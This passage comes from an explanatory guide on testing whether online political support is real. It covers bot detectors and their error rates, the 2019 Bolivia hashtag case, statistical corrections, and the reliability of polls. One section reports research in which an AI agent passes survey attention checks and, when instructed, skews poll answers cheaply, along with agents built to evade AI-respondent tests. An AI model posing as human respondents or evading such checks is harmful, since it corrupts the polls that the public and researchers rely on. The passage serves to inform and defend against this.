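Software does most of this checking, scoring each account, post or group for how suspicious it looks. Researchers usually rate these detectors by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has 0.5. An analyst cannot work out from the AUC how many real people a detector will flag, because that depends on the score at which the analyst calls something fake.

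### The account

Analysts can check an account's age, posting history and followers, and how complete its profile is. Operators who need thousands of accounts often create them in bulk shortly before use, and few strangers follow them. These records are also hard to falsify because the platform sets the creation date and followers accumulate slowly, whereas an operator with a language model can rewrite any post in seconds.

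In *Account-history features for social bot detection*, Katyal (2026) tested how much account records reveal without any text. The test used 2,432 Twitter accounts, of which human reviewers had labelled 1,045 as bots. A model that used only 24 facts about each account, such as its age, its followers and the digits in its name, had an AUC of 0.977. A model that used only the profile description and one post had an AUC of 0.830, and a model that used both kinds of information had 0.981, so the text added almost nothing. The account-only model caught 89 per cent of the bots, and 93 per cent of the accounts it flagged were bots. It also flagged about 70 of the 1,387 real users, or 5 per cent.

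Katyal then altered the bots' posts so that they looked more like human ones on the surface. The text-based model's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.785, and to 0.466, worse than guessing, in a harsher version of the test. The account-only model's score could not change because that model does not use the posts.

The test probably overstates how well account checks work, because the real users in it were unusual. About 46 per cent had Twitter's verified badge, and the geometric mean of their follower counts was close to 10,000. In a background sample of 19.4 million accounts that tweeted between 2020 and early 2023, only 0.35 per cent were verified and the median account had 154 followers (Elmas, 2026, *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?*). A model that has learned to separate bots from well-known people may mistake a student who joined last week for a bot. The bots in Katyal's set probably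 also predate modern language models, since the test measured every account's age as of 1 January 2018.

Account age is weakest as evidence during a crisis, when many real people open new accounts. Thousands of Tigrayans joined Twitter after the war cut them off from their relatives, and many of them would have failed a check based on account age. Such a check also misses fake accounts with long, ordinary histories. If an operator has taken over a real person's account, an abrupt change of language, subject or habits may be the only sign.

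People's instincts about which accounts are bots are a poor substitute for these records. Elmas studied 1.18 million checks that members of the public ran on Twitter accounts with Botometer, a free tool from Indiana University that rated how bot-like an account was. The median checked account was 1,418 days old, about twice the age of the median account in the background sample. Twitter automatically generated names ending in a long string of digits, and 8.8 per cent of ordinary accounts had one, though many people treat such names as the mark of a bot. Sometimes five or more people checked the same account on one day. Among the accounts that drew these crowds, those that mostly replied to others had a median bot score of 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, the lowest for any kind of behaviour. Elmas suggests that people who check a combative arguer are usually checking a human. The crowds' suspicions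 were still of some use, since by August 2026 the platform had suspended 22 per cent of the accounts that drew a crowd, against an estimated 13 per cent of checked accounts in general.

### The content

Independent people rarely write the same forty words in the same order, so copied text is good evidence of a common source. An analyst can find copies by searching for one distinctive phrase. Matching text shows that the posts are not separate opinions, but the people posting them may still be real, as were the Tigrayan relatives who pasted ready-made tweets.

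Varied AI-written text has weakened this check more than any other. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages about the 2025 conflicts between Israel, Gaza and Iran from 195 public channels on Telegram, a messaging app whose channels broadcast to subscribers. They then had a language model write fictional campaigns, each with five to twenty invented channels, and added these to the data without posting anything online. Because they knew which channels were fake, they could count what each detector missed.

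A search for identical text found every campaign that copied and pasted its posts. When the model reworded each post, its AUC fell to between 0.36 and 0.53, about what guessing would give. A looser search for overlapping words did better, with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.93 for stories about distinctive invented organisations and 0.74 to 0.80 for vague rumours with no memorable names.

Some analysts therefore look for signs that a machine wrote the text. Detectors of AI writing rely on statistical patterns in word choice and phrasing, but most social media posts are too short for them to work well. In *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) took 73,521 messages that real people had written on Reddit and Telegram in 17 languages, had two language models write replies imitating each person's style, and trained detectors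 to tell these replies from the real messages. On new messages of the same kind, their best detector had an AUC of 0.97, while three general-purpose methods scored 0.68 or less.

They then tried the detectors on Fox8-23, a collection of real Twitter bot accounts that one of the team, Filippo Menczer, had earlier helped to identify. The accounts were caught because they had posted messages revealing that an AI wrote them. On single posts, the best detector had an AUC of 0.72, so an analyst who relied on it to judge individual posts would make many mistakes.

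Judging whole accounts worked much better than judging single posts. When Trokhymovych and colleagues averaged the scores of all an account's posts, their best detector reached 0.989 on Fox8-23, and about twenty posts per account were enough to reach roughly 0.97. An analyst with a limited budget should therefore collect twenty posts from each of fifty accounts rather than one post from each of a thousand.

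These figures are probably too optimistic for 2026. The Fox8-23 bots gave themselves away and ran on early models, and Trokhymovych and colleagues warn that detectors that do well on them may perform very poorly on today's bots. Text from the larger of their two models was harder to detect. One general-purpose method's AUC fell from 0.74 on the smaller model to 0.63 on the larger, though the best trained detector lost less than two points. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones write better. The best detector had an AUC of at least 0.93 in sixteen of the languages tested but only 0.73 in Chinese, and the languages tested included none indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa.

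Even a correct finding that AI wrote a post is weak evidence of a synthetic persona. People who write in a second language use AI to translate and polish their posts, and a dissident may use it to disguise a recognisable style. Activists addressing foreigners in English have more reason than most to use AI in these ways.

Analysts can measure how often a detector wrongly flags human writing as AI-written in a particular setting by running it on text from before language models existed. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) reports this test on scientific papers. One method, which estimates the AI-written share of a whole collection from its adjectives, put the share at 13.1 per cent for old review papers and 1.9 per cent for other old papers, when the true figure was zero. A commercial detector, Pangram, flagged none of them. The same test would work on social media posts in Amharic or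 Tagalog if analysts can find enough old ones.

### The campaign

Accounts may act together even when each one looks normal and every post reads differently. Analysts look for groups that post at the same moments, share the same links, promote or attack the same people, or make the same claims in different words. Any two accounts will sometimes do these things by chance. A group that does them far more often than expected from how much it posts probably has an organiser.

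Observers can easily compare posting times and links, but operators can easily avoid leaving matches in either. In the Telegram test, a detector that compared posting times had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 against campaigns whose channels posted within five minutes of each other, and 0.42 to 0.54 against the rest. A detector that compared links was perfect when the fake posts shared a link and useless when they did not. Both detectors are worth running because many operators are careless, but passing them shows only that a campaign avoided those two mistakes.

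Comparing posts by meaning works better when the wording changes. Software can turn each post into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar numbers even in different languages. With this method, Antonakaki and Ioannidis picked out every campaign that pushed its message often, including those that posted half in Russian and half in English. When they set the detector to catch 80 per cent of the fake channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3 per cent of the real ones.

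It did much worse against quiet campaigns. An analyst who reviewed the ten most suspicious channels would have found one fake at best. In the hardest test, catching eight of ten fake channels meant also flagging 16.6 per cent of the 195 real ones, or about four wrong accusations for each right one. A quiet campaign of ten channels adds little to a count of posts, so missing it may not matter much to someone judging a hashtag. But no campaign in the test had more than twenty channels, so the results do not show how the method would perform against thousands of accounts.

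The rate of wrong accusations also varied by group. In that hardest test the detector flagged 27 per cent of the channels aligned with Iran and 30 per cent of those offering alternative views of geopolitics, but 2 per cent of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The word-overlap detector had a different bias. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, it flagged five of only eight Israeli channels (62.5 per cent) and 8 per cent of the Palestinian and Arab ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo the same officials resemble one another, and the detectors cannot distinguish that resemblance from deliberate coordination. An analyst who used either tool to compare two sides of a conflict could mistake a difference in editorial habits for a difference in honesty.

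Antonakaki and Ioannidis also inserted campaigns into a simulated Telegram in which a language model wrote nearly all the ordinary posts. The meaning-based detector did little better than guessing there, with AUCs of 0.57 to 0.61, because the simulated channels were about forty times more alike than real ones. Channels on real platforms may also become more alike as more people write with AI. Some of the simulated channels restated the campaign's claims, and the detector flagged several of these as members of the campaign. It could likewise flag real citizens who come to believe a fabricated slogan and repeat it.

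Shared targets are just as ambiguous, since admirers of a politician all praise that politician and real activists tag the same officials.

### "There was no coup": Bolivia, November 2019

Evo Morales resigned as president of Bolivia on 10 November 2019, after a disputed election and weeks of protest. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights (IACHR, 2019) records that the heads of the armed forces and the police had asked him to go. His supporters called it a coup, and his opponents a popular uprising against electoral fraud. The same day, an English text addressed to "Friends from everywhere" and denying that there had been a coup began to spread on Twitter. The greeting and the language suggest that its writer was addressing foreigners.

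According to DFRLab's *Amid the crisis in Bolivia, a Twitter flood of coup denial*, 1,263 accounts posted or reposted this text about 1,600 times between 10 November and the morning of 12 November. Of those accounts, 110, or 8.7 per cent, were created that month. That share is less suspicious than it sounds, since 9.2 per cent of the ordinary accounts in Elmas's later sample were no more than thirty days old. It is more suspicious that 77 of the 110 were created on a single day, 11 November. DFRLab also found 43 accounts that had no followers or followed nobody. A day later 36 of them were still online, and 31 of those had been created on 11 November.

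DFRLab found three more copied texts, one in English and two in Spanish, which attacked Morales as illegitimate. At least 1,435 accounts posted one or more of the four texts, and the true number is higher because the search missed slightly altered copies. Six of the accounts spreading the second English text had no followers and no personal picture, were created on 11 November and posted only about Bolivia. DFRLab thought these were probably bots. It found some overlap between the groups spreading the four texts, but little evidence of one large botnet (a network of automated accounts run by a single operator), and it could not identify who was behind them.

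Not all of the 1,263 accounts supported the message. The one that spread it most belonged to an apparently real critic who was collecting copies to shame the people posting them. According to The Verge's *Bot campaign on Twitter fuels confusion about Bolivian unrest*, a real critic of Morales seems to have written the first versions, which automated accounts then took up.

Much larger numbers soon circulated. Morning Star's *Tens of thousands of fake Twitter accounts set up* reported that Julián Macías Tovar, head of social media for the Spanish left-wing party Podemos, had found more than 68,000 false accounts supporting the overthrow. Part of his evidence was that more than 55,000 of the 135,473 followers of Luis Fernando Camacho, a leader of the opposition to Morales, had joined within the previous 18 days. The figure then appeared, more cautiously worded, in the human rights commission's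 report. Derysh (2020), in *Cyber Rambo*, quotes the commission as writing that the data "would show" about 68,000 newly created accounts among 252,090 that had shared 14 hashtags. MintPress News, a partisan American site, cited a separate count by First Draft, an organisation that works on misinformation, of accounts using a single hashtag.

| Who counted | What they counted | Accounts | New accounts among them |
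|---|---|---|---|
| DFRLab | One English text, 10–12 November | 1,263 | 110 from November |
| DFRLab | Four copied texts, 10–12 November | 1,435 | No total |
| First Draft | One hashtag, #BoliviaNoHayGolpe | 17,427 | Almost a third from 11 November |
| Macías Tovar and the commission | Fourteen hashtags, 9–17 November | 252,090 | About 68,000 |

Most of the gap comes from counting different things. DFRLab counted people who passed on particular sentences over two days, while the largest figure covers everyone who used any of 14 hashtags over nine days. The rest comes from labelling, since Macías Tovar described 68,000 new accounts as false. First Draft made no judgement about whether its accounts were bots. The largest count may also be incomplete. The commission gave the total number of tweets as 1,048,575, which is exactly how many rows an Excel worksheet holds below a header row. The file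 was probably full, in which case the counts cover only the tweets that fitted.

The new accounts could belong to real people, since a national crisis draws people to a platform, especially one that only 9 per cent of Bolivians used the year before. But bulk creation could also explain why almost a third of the hashtag's users joined on a single day. DFRLab's *A glimpse into the 2020 Bolivian presidential election on Twitter* (2020) reports that of 87,500 accounts that posted about the election in October 2020, only around 200 dated from the day after the resignation. If thousands of politically minded Bolivians had joined that day, one might expect more of them to have posted about the next election. This is some evidence that the accounts were throwaways, but people who join in a crisis also lose interest, and nobody outside Twitter had the records that could settle the question.

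Some of the supposed bots were certainly people. Journalists and other users labelled accounts as bots because they were new and had digits in their names. One account that a user had called an "obvious bot" replied with a video that apparently showed the man who ran it. Derysh describes a Bolivian-born US Army veteran who wrote a short program that reposted the hashtags more than 13,000 times from a single account, at up to 69 a second. His reposts were equal to about 1.2 per cent of the commission's tweet total. He published a photograph of his Bolivian identity card to prove that he existed. He sincerely opposed Morales and used automation, so a test for automated behaviour would correctly flag his account, but it would be wrong to conclude from the flag that he was invented.

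Checking account ages would also have given a lopsided picture of the two camps. Derysh quotes an Argentine researcher who found almost no new accounts supporting Morales. Yet according to Atlantic Council's *Disinformation Venezuela*, most of the widely used hashtags at the time supported him, and the Venezuelan government pushed two of them. One, meaning "Evo, the world is with you", had 72,000 mentions on 10 and 11 November, and more than half of those that carried a location came from Venezuela. A government whose officials and broadcasters are already on Twitter does not need to create new accounts.

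The accusation of fakery then became propaganda itself. The Kremlin-linked outlet Redfish promoted the story of a large bot network, and the Russian state broadcaster RT reported on the bots based on one Twitter user's assessment. DFRLab noted that the copied text had probably backfired, because jokes about it persuaded some readers that there had been a coup after all.

Facebook later confirmed a much smaller operation aimed at Bolivians. In August 2020 it removed 55 accounts, 42 pages and 36 Instagram accounts that it attributed to CLS Strategies, an American communications firm. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *A US PR Firm Steps Into Contested Elections* describes eleven pages about Bolivia, which mainly backed the interim president, Jeanine Áñez. The firm had a disclosed contract with her government. All eleven pages dated from February 2020, and each had four managers in the United States,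 one in Venezuela and one in Bolivia. Outsiders could not have seen that pattern without Facebook's help. Six of the removed profiles appeared to be the real accounts of the firm's employees, so a search for invented people would have missed them.

### Error rates and the size of the problem

After a detector flags some of the accounts behind a hashtag, the analyst still has to work out how many are really fake. Suppose 10,000 accounts take part and 500 of them, or 5 per cent, are fake. A detector that catches 80 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real users, the same false positive rate as in Katyal's test, would flag 400 fakes and 475 of the 9,500 real users. More than half of the flagged accounts would be genuine, and an analyst who reported the raw result would put the fake share at 8.75 per cent instead of 5.

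Because real users are so numerous, even a low error rate can produce many false detections, and these make up a larger share of all detections as fakes become rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which one item in a thousand breaks a platform's rules. If a labeller wrongly flags one in a thousand of the remaining items, it produces about as many false detections as true ones.

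If the analyst knows the error rates, a formula removes the distortion. Let π be the true share of fakes, s the share of fakes that the detector catches and f the share of real users that it wrongly flags. The share it flags in total, p, is then πs + (1 − π)f. Solving for π gives

π = (p − f) / (s − f).

Subtracting f removes the flags that would appear if nobody were fake, and the division scales the result up to account for the fakes the detector missed. Here, (8.75 − 5) / (80 − 5) = 3.75 / 75, or 5 per cent, which is the correct answer. This is called the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978. It gives only the total, so the analyst still does not know which 400 of the 875 flagged accounts are fake.

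If the fakes are new AI-run accounts and the detector catches only 20 per cent of them, it flags 100 fakes and the same 475 real people, or 5.75 per cent of all accounts. The analyst, who still believes that the detector catches 80 per cent, calculates (5.75 − 5) / 75 and reports that 1 per cent of the accounts are fake, with no way to see the mistake from the output.

| True share of fakes | Fakes the detector catches | Fakes flagged | Real users flagged | Total flagged | Corrected share, assuming 80% caught |
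|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 400 | 475 | 8.75% | 5% |
| 5% | 20% | 100 | 475 | 5.75% | 1% |
| 20% | 20% | 400 | 400 | 8% | 4% |

The last row is the most worrying because a hashtag where 20% of accounts are modern fakes looks cleaner than one where 5% are old-fashioned bots.

The drop from 80 to 20 per cent is hypothetical, but researchers have measured large drops in practice. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) compares detectors on two collections of AI-driven accounts. LMBot, an earlier detector, was right about 90 per cent of the time on Fox8-23 but 49 per cent of the time on BotSim-24, which comes from a simulated botnet. The paper's own detector scored about 98 per cent on both, but this does not show how it would do on other data. Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, reviewed 215 papers and found similarly varied results.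 Accuracy was above 98 per cent in some experiments, while in another up to 29.6 per cent of AI-enhanced bots escaped detection. *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning* (2026) treats the loss of accuracy on unfamiliar data as a central problem for the field.

An error in the false positive rate does as much harm. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of scientific peer review, used the same correction and measured its classifier's error rates on 164 hand-checked pairs of comments, 94 of which were true negatives. With a sample that small, the measured rate is imprecise. If an analyst measured a false positive rate of 5 per cent on 94 real users, the true rate could easily be 2 or 8 per cent. In the example with 8.75 per cent flagged, the corrected share of fakes would then be 8.7 or 1.0 per cent. To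 account for this, the study recalculated its result thousands of times with slightly different error rates and published the range. It also noted that the correction assumes constant error rates across all the data, which is a strong assumption for a hashtag that mixes languages, countries and types of account.

Analysts can measure a detector's false positive rate by testing it on real users from the country in question, including recent joiners and people who post a lot. The detection rate is harder to measure because known fakes are the ones somebody has already caught, so a detector's score on them is likely to overstate how well it finds the rest.

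### What a clean result is worth

A detector gives a clean result when it flags nobody, or no more accounts than it would flag among real users. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines the same situation with AI judges used to find faults in automated customer transactions. The judges caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault that people found. When a detector is that weak, a flag rate of zero sets no upper limit on the true rate, and only independent checks by people can set one.

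The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the lack of a flag suggests that an account is real. In the example, 95 per cent of real users and 20 per cent of older bots go unflagged. A real user is therefore 4.75 times as likely as an older bot to go unflagged, which makes the lack of a flag useful evidence. But 80 per cent of new AI accounts also go unflagged, so for them the ratio is 95 to 80, or about 1.2. An analyst who was unsure whether an account was real or a new AI account should be nearly as unsure after the detector has passed it.

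Finding no signs of fabrication is stronger evidence against some kinds of campaign than others. If a search for copied text finds nothing, there was probably no sizable copy-and-paste campaign, because such searches rarely miss one. If a comparison of posts' meanings finds no unusual cluster, it is unlikely that a small group of accounts is heavily repeating one message. Neither result is much evidence against a large number of AI-run accounts that each post a little, and a single short post is too little to judge.

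Even a perfect detector of fake accounts cannot show that the genuine ones belong to the people whose opinion the observer wants to know, or that their owners formed their views independently, which the effective number of voices measures. In October 2020, accounts that gave their location as Argentina or Venezuela wrote about 40 per cent of the tweets that DFRLab collected on Bolivia's election, while accounts in Bolivia wrote about 13.5 per cent. Even if all the accounts had belonged to real, sincere people, and so passed the detector, most of the opinions in the sample would still have come from people with no vote.

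## Checking online support against other evidence

An observer who has checked the accounts still needs evidence from outside the platforms. All such evidence can be faked, but the difficulty varies greatly with the type of evidence and who is faking it. A government that runs an election can change the result in one office, while an exile movement has almost no way to do so. Either could easily fill an online poll with fake responses. Observers should therefore work out whom they suspect before deciding which evidence to trust. The ranking below is a judgement, and conditions in a particular country can change it.

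| Evidence | Cost of faking for a campaign outside government | Cost of faking for the government | What AI has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | Very high | Low where it controls the count | Little, though forging a result sheet is easier |
| Strikes | High | High to stage, low to hide | Little beyond false footage |
| Face-to-face and telephone surveys with random selection | High | Moderate, through permits and fear | Dishonest interviewers can invent better interviews |
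| Crowds | Moderate | Low, since it can order employees to attend | Pictures alone no longer prove a crowd |
| Donations | Moderate | Low | Little |
| Interviews and local observers | Moderate | Low where it controls access | Invented people can appear on remote calls |
| Online panels that anyone can join | Low | Low | AI agents can answer the questions |

### Votes, strikes and donations

Votes are the best evidence of support where voters have a real choice and officials count honestly. Independent observers can test the count with a parallel tabulation, in which they record the results announced at a random sample of polling stations and compare the projected total with the official national figure. One office can falsify a national total, but it would need the help of thousands of officials to make thousands of local results agree with it. After Venezuela's presidential election in July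 2024, the opposition published tally sheets from more than four-fifths of the voting machines. The sheets showed its candidate far ahead of Nicolás Maduro, whom the electoral authority had declared the winner. AI makes a single sheet easier to forge, but a forged sheet would still have to match the copies held by other parties' witnesses.

Even an honest vote measures support only for candidates the authorities allowed to run, so it cannot show support for a leader who has never been on a ballot. Its results also go out of date.

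Strikers lose a day's pay and may lose their jobs, so few people strike to impress foreigners. Observers can measure strikes from shop closures, port traffic, electricity use or employers' own figures. They usually go wrong in judging why people stopped work. Shopkeepers may close because they fear a brick through the window, and workers may want higher wages and have no view on the politician who claims the strike as his own. A strike is stronger evidence of support for a leader when the leader names the day in advance and people with no other reason to stop work stay at home.

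Donations show commitment when many people give small sums. The total matters less, because one rich backer can supply it. A backer can also imitate many donors by splitting the money into thousands of small payments. A payment company can check whether the cards belong to different people, but a running total on a campaign's website deserves no more trust than a count of likes. Much of the money may also come from abroad, and people who live under a hostile government may not dare to give.

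### Surveys that choose their respondents

In a random-sample survey, researchers visit randomly selected homes or call randomly generated telephone numbers, so supporters cannot volunteer to take part. In a country of 20 million adults where a movement has 30,000 disciplined followers, a random sample of 1,500 adults would include about two of those followers on average, but all 30,000 could answer a website poll open to anyone.

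Recruiting people offline also protects polls against fraud for money. Pew Research Center's *Q&A* on threats to polling explains that the centre recruits its American panel by post from a list of home addresses. Members have one account each, answer fewer than two surveys a month and earn about $11 for each, so a member who used AI to answer them would make roughly $22 a month. Someone running five AI accounts on surveys that anyone can join might make $30,000.

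Surveys of randomly selected people can also go wrong. Many people refuse to take part. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (Parikh, Cen and Podimata, 2026) reports that American telephone response rates fell from over 35 per cent in the 1990s to 6 per cent in 2018. Interviewers may skip dangerous districts or make up answers at home. Language models make invented answers more convincing, so survey firms need audio recordings, location records and repeat calls to a share of the respondents. In many countries the government also decides which firms may run surveys and what they may ask. An observer should find out who did the fieldwork as well as whose name is on the report.

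### Online panels and AI respondents

Most cheap polls now come from opt-in panels, whose members sign themselves up and answer for a small reward. Human respondents were a problem for these panels before AI was. Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* quotes the researcher Litman, who found that apparent bots were often people abroad who knew little English and filled in surveys for money.

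In *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, Mercer (2026) defines bogus respondents as people who make no effort to answer truthfully. Pew surveyed 11,114 opt-in respondents just after the 2024 US election and included four questions to which the true answer was almost certainly no. Ten per cent said they had been to the International Space Station, and 18 per cent said yes to at least one of the four. Removing that 18 per cent cut the share who said yes to at least ten of fifteen unrelated questions from 7 per cent to 1 per cent. Keeping only respondents who matched voter records raised that share to 12 per cent, because it mostly removed honest people who would not give their names.

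Bogus respondents' habit of saying yes can inflate measured support. Suppose 40 per cent of genuine respondents approve of a leader, and 15 per cent of the sample is bogus and approves of everything. The poll will show 0.85 × 40 + 15, or 49 per cent approval, even if nobody was trying to help the leader.

Sean Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, showed that someone could now do this on purpose. In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (PNAS, 2025), Westwood built an AI agent that reads a survey, answers as an assigned person and remembers its earlier answers. The agent ran on OpenAI's o4-mini with one general set of instructions, and most experiments used 300 invented people. The study covered 139 questions and 43,800 evaluations.

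The agent took each of 20 attention checks, questions meant to catch careless respondents, 300 times. It made 10 errors in 6,000 attempts, a pass rate of 99.8 per cent. It never claimed to have done something impossible, such as visiting the moon. Westwood then told it to favour one party. On a question about the 2028 presidential election, the share choosing the Republican rose from 38.3 per cent to 97.3 per cent under a pro-Republican instruction and fell to 1 per cent under a pro-Democratic one. The invented respondents' reported party membership barely changed, so checking the sample's make-up would not have revealed the manipulation. Each completed survey cost about five cents.

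Westwood also took seven leading national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign, averaging 1,599 respondents, and calculated that between 10 and 52 such agents would have been enough to change who was ahead. So few were enough because the race was close. If real respondents in a poll of 1,600 split 20 to 80 against a leader, it would take 960 additional fake respondents to produce a tie, and they would make up more than a third of the enlarged sample. A few fake respondents can therefore reverse a narrow lead but cannot make a fringe figure look like a national favourite.

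The replies in 2026 mostly accepted that an agent can complete a survey but disputed that large numbers of agents were doing so. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argued that Westwood had not shown an agent joining a managed panel, building up a history there and evading the company's checks over time. That describes the experiment fairly, since it generated most answers without entering them into a survey. Rothschild and colleagues also objected that outsiders could not test the agent because Westwood had withheld code. One of them works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it. PNAS rejected their letter.

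Prolific paid for a study that supports the same conclusion. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that the study flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies as probably AI, compared with 16 per cent of 400 responses from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed out that Prolific had a financial stake and that nobody outside the company could examine its detector.

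Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, provide the best evidence so far, because they tested their checks on people in person. They surveyed 211 volunteers face to face, kept the five tests that these volunteers almost never failed but AI agents often did, and then ran the survey on seven platforms. Among the volunteers, 2.4 per cent failed at least one test. The figure was 6.0 per cent on Prolific, not a statistically significant difference, and 41.0 per cent on Mechanical Turk. The other five platforms fell between 8.6 and 19.6 per cent. The platform samples were small, from 76 to 205 respondents, and some failures probably came from humans pasting in text. The suspected AI respondents rated using AI on surveys as far more ethical than the others did, and removing them brought Mechanical Turk's average rating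 close to that of the volunteers.

Independent experts also built agents to beat the tests. The tests caught every agent whose builder had not seen them, but they never caught the one agent whose builder knew them all and could practise on the survey. That agent cost $6.23 per survey, and the survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues find this reassuring, since nobody would run it for profit. But a government or party would not need to make a profit, and 500 false respondents would cost it about $3,100. A sponsor would still need accounts that the panel company accepts and invites. None of these studies documents a political actor stuffing a poll this way.

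Stricter identity checks would make online support harder to fake, but Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) warn in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies* that the checks would also drive away political minorities and anyone with reason to avoid being registered. In a repressive country, those are often the people whose opinions a foreign observer most wants to hear.

### Why simulated answers are not a poll

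Some companies now poll language models instead of people. They tell a model to answer as, say, a conservative woman in her thirties, repeat this for thousands of invented people and publish the totals. Researchers call this silicon sampling. The news site Axios reported that 88 per cent of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem, and later corrected the story to explain that Aaru, the company behind the figure, simulates people with AI (Tangermann, *Chat, Who's Gonna Win the Election?*).

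In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared GPT-4o-mini's answers to policy questions with those of real Americans. They took 84 questions from a 2022 survey of about 60,000 adults and split the respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and sex. For each of the 1,680 combinations of question and group, they asked the model 20 times to answer as a member of the group. The simulated people agreed with one another far too much, and often all 20 gave the same answer where real members of the group were divided.

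Asking the model to estimate the percentages directly worked better in 77 per cent of the combinations. This method was still less accurate for conservative groups, and its estimates of average opinion were worse towards both political extremes. Its accuracy may be partly due to the model's training data, which ran to October 2023 and could have included the survey results published that March.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but newer ones have a related fault. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far each real respondent was from the most similar simulated one, and divided that by the distance to the most similar other real person. A score of 1 means the simulated people resemble the population as well as a second real sample would. On 100 questions from an American survey of values, six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28.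 A crude program that drew each answer at random from the real totals, without making one person's answers fit together, scored 1.16. Stronger models such as GPT-5.4 came closer to the crude program's score or slightly beat it, but none matched a simple statistical model fitted to the real answers, which scored 1.04.

Simulated polls also look more certain than they are. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) calculated ranges from answers simulated by GPT-3.5. These ranges should have contained the true American average 85 per cent of the time, but did so 3 per cent of the time. Simulating more answers only narrows the range around the same wrong number. The errors can also all be in the same direction. Parikh and colleagues asked nine set-ups of 2024-era models to predict opinion of Kamala Harris each day. All nine overstated her popularity compared with five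 polls, and internet access did not fix this.

Future models may imitate Americans' survey answers well, because thousands of American surveys exist to learn from and test against. But an observer usually wants an answer about a country with few honest polls, where nobody could tell whether the imitation had worked. Accuracy varies even within well-surveyed places. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites work in Singapore in which simulations were much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44 than for young Chinese men. A model that learns about a country from the internet may also absorb the campaign the observer is trying to check.

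*The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026), from the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), reserves "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from people, and requires researchers to identify any responses that AI created. It also requires them to publish who paid, how they recruited respondents, how many were human, the dates, the exact questions, the weighting and the quality checks. An observer can check any poll cited in support of a hashtag against that list, and a poll is not usable evidence if the firm will not say how it found its respondents.

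### Fear and hidden opinion

People who live under a repressive government may lie to an honest interviewer. The economist Timur Kuran named this preference falsification, which means publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social or political pressure. His 1991 article on the fall of communism in Eastern Europe, *Now Out of Never*, uses the idea to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who make them.

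Kuran's example has ten people, each of whom will openly oppose the government once a certain share of the group does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100 per cent. One person protests at once, which makes 10 per cent, and nobody joins because the next threshold is 20. If one of the 20s falls to 10, that person joins and brings the total to 20 per cent, which is enough for the next person, and so on until nine of the ten are protesting. Private opinion has hardly changed, but open opposition has grown from one person to nine. Where people hide their opposition like this, an observer should expect both polls and street protests to understate it, perhaps for years, and then to change within days.

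A list experiment is meant to measure opinions people may hide, without asking anyone to reveal theirs. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups. Respondents in one group see the names of three politicians and say how many they support, without saying which. The other group sees the same names plus the president's. Because the groups are random, any difference between their average counts should come from support for the president.

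Suppose 1,000 people see the short list and support 1.20 names on average, while 1,000 see the long list and support 1.85. The difference is 0.65, so an estimated 65 per cent support the president. If 80 per cent say they support the president when asked directly, fear may account for about 15 points of that figure. With typical variation in the answers, though, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, compared with less than 2 points if all 2,000 people were asked directly. The method also fails to protect people who support none of the four names on the long list. Answering zero would reveal that they do not support the president, so they may say one instead.

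The results of list experiments can be hard to interpret, as studies in Russia show. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2017), in *Is Putin's popularity real?*, ran list experiments in early 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at about 80 per cent, within 10 points of the direct answers. They concluded that most of this support was sincere. They repeated the experiments between late 2020 and mid-2022 for *Is Putin's popularity (still) real?*, and this time the estimates were 10 to 20 points below the polls. But they also ran placebo experiments, which test the method on subjects that people have no reason to hide, and these suggested that the lists themselves were producing figures that were too low.

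In the example above, suppose a placebo test, using a list with a harmless fourth name, gave an estimate 10 points below the direct answer. The method would then account for 10 points of the president's 15-point gap. The remaining 5 might reflect fear, but they are within the margin of error. A list experiment without a placebo test should not persuade an observer that a dictator is secretly unpopular.

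### Crowds

In the 1960s Herbert Jacobs, a journalism lecturer at Berkeley, worked out a way to count student protesters from an office window. His method, which people still use, multiplies the area a crowd covers by an estimate of how tightly people are standing. A loose crowd has about one person per square metre, a dense one about 2.4, and one too tight to walk through a little over four.

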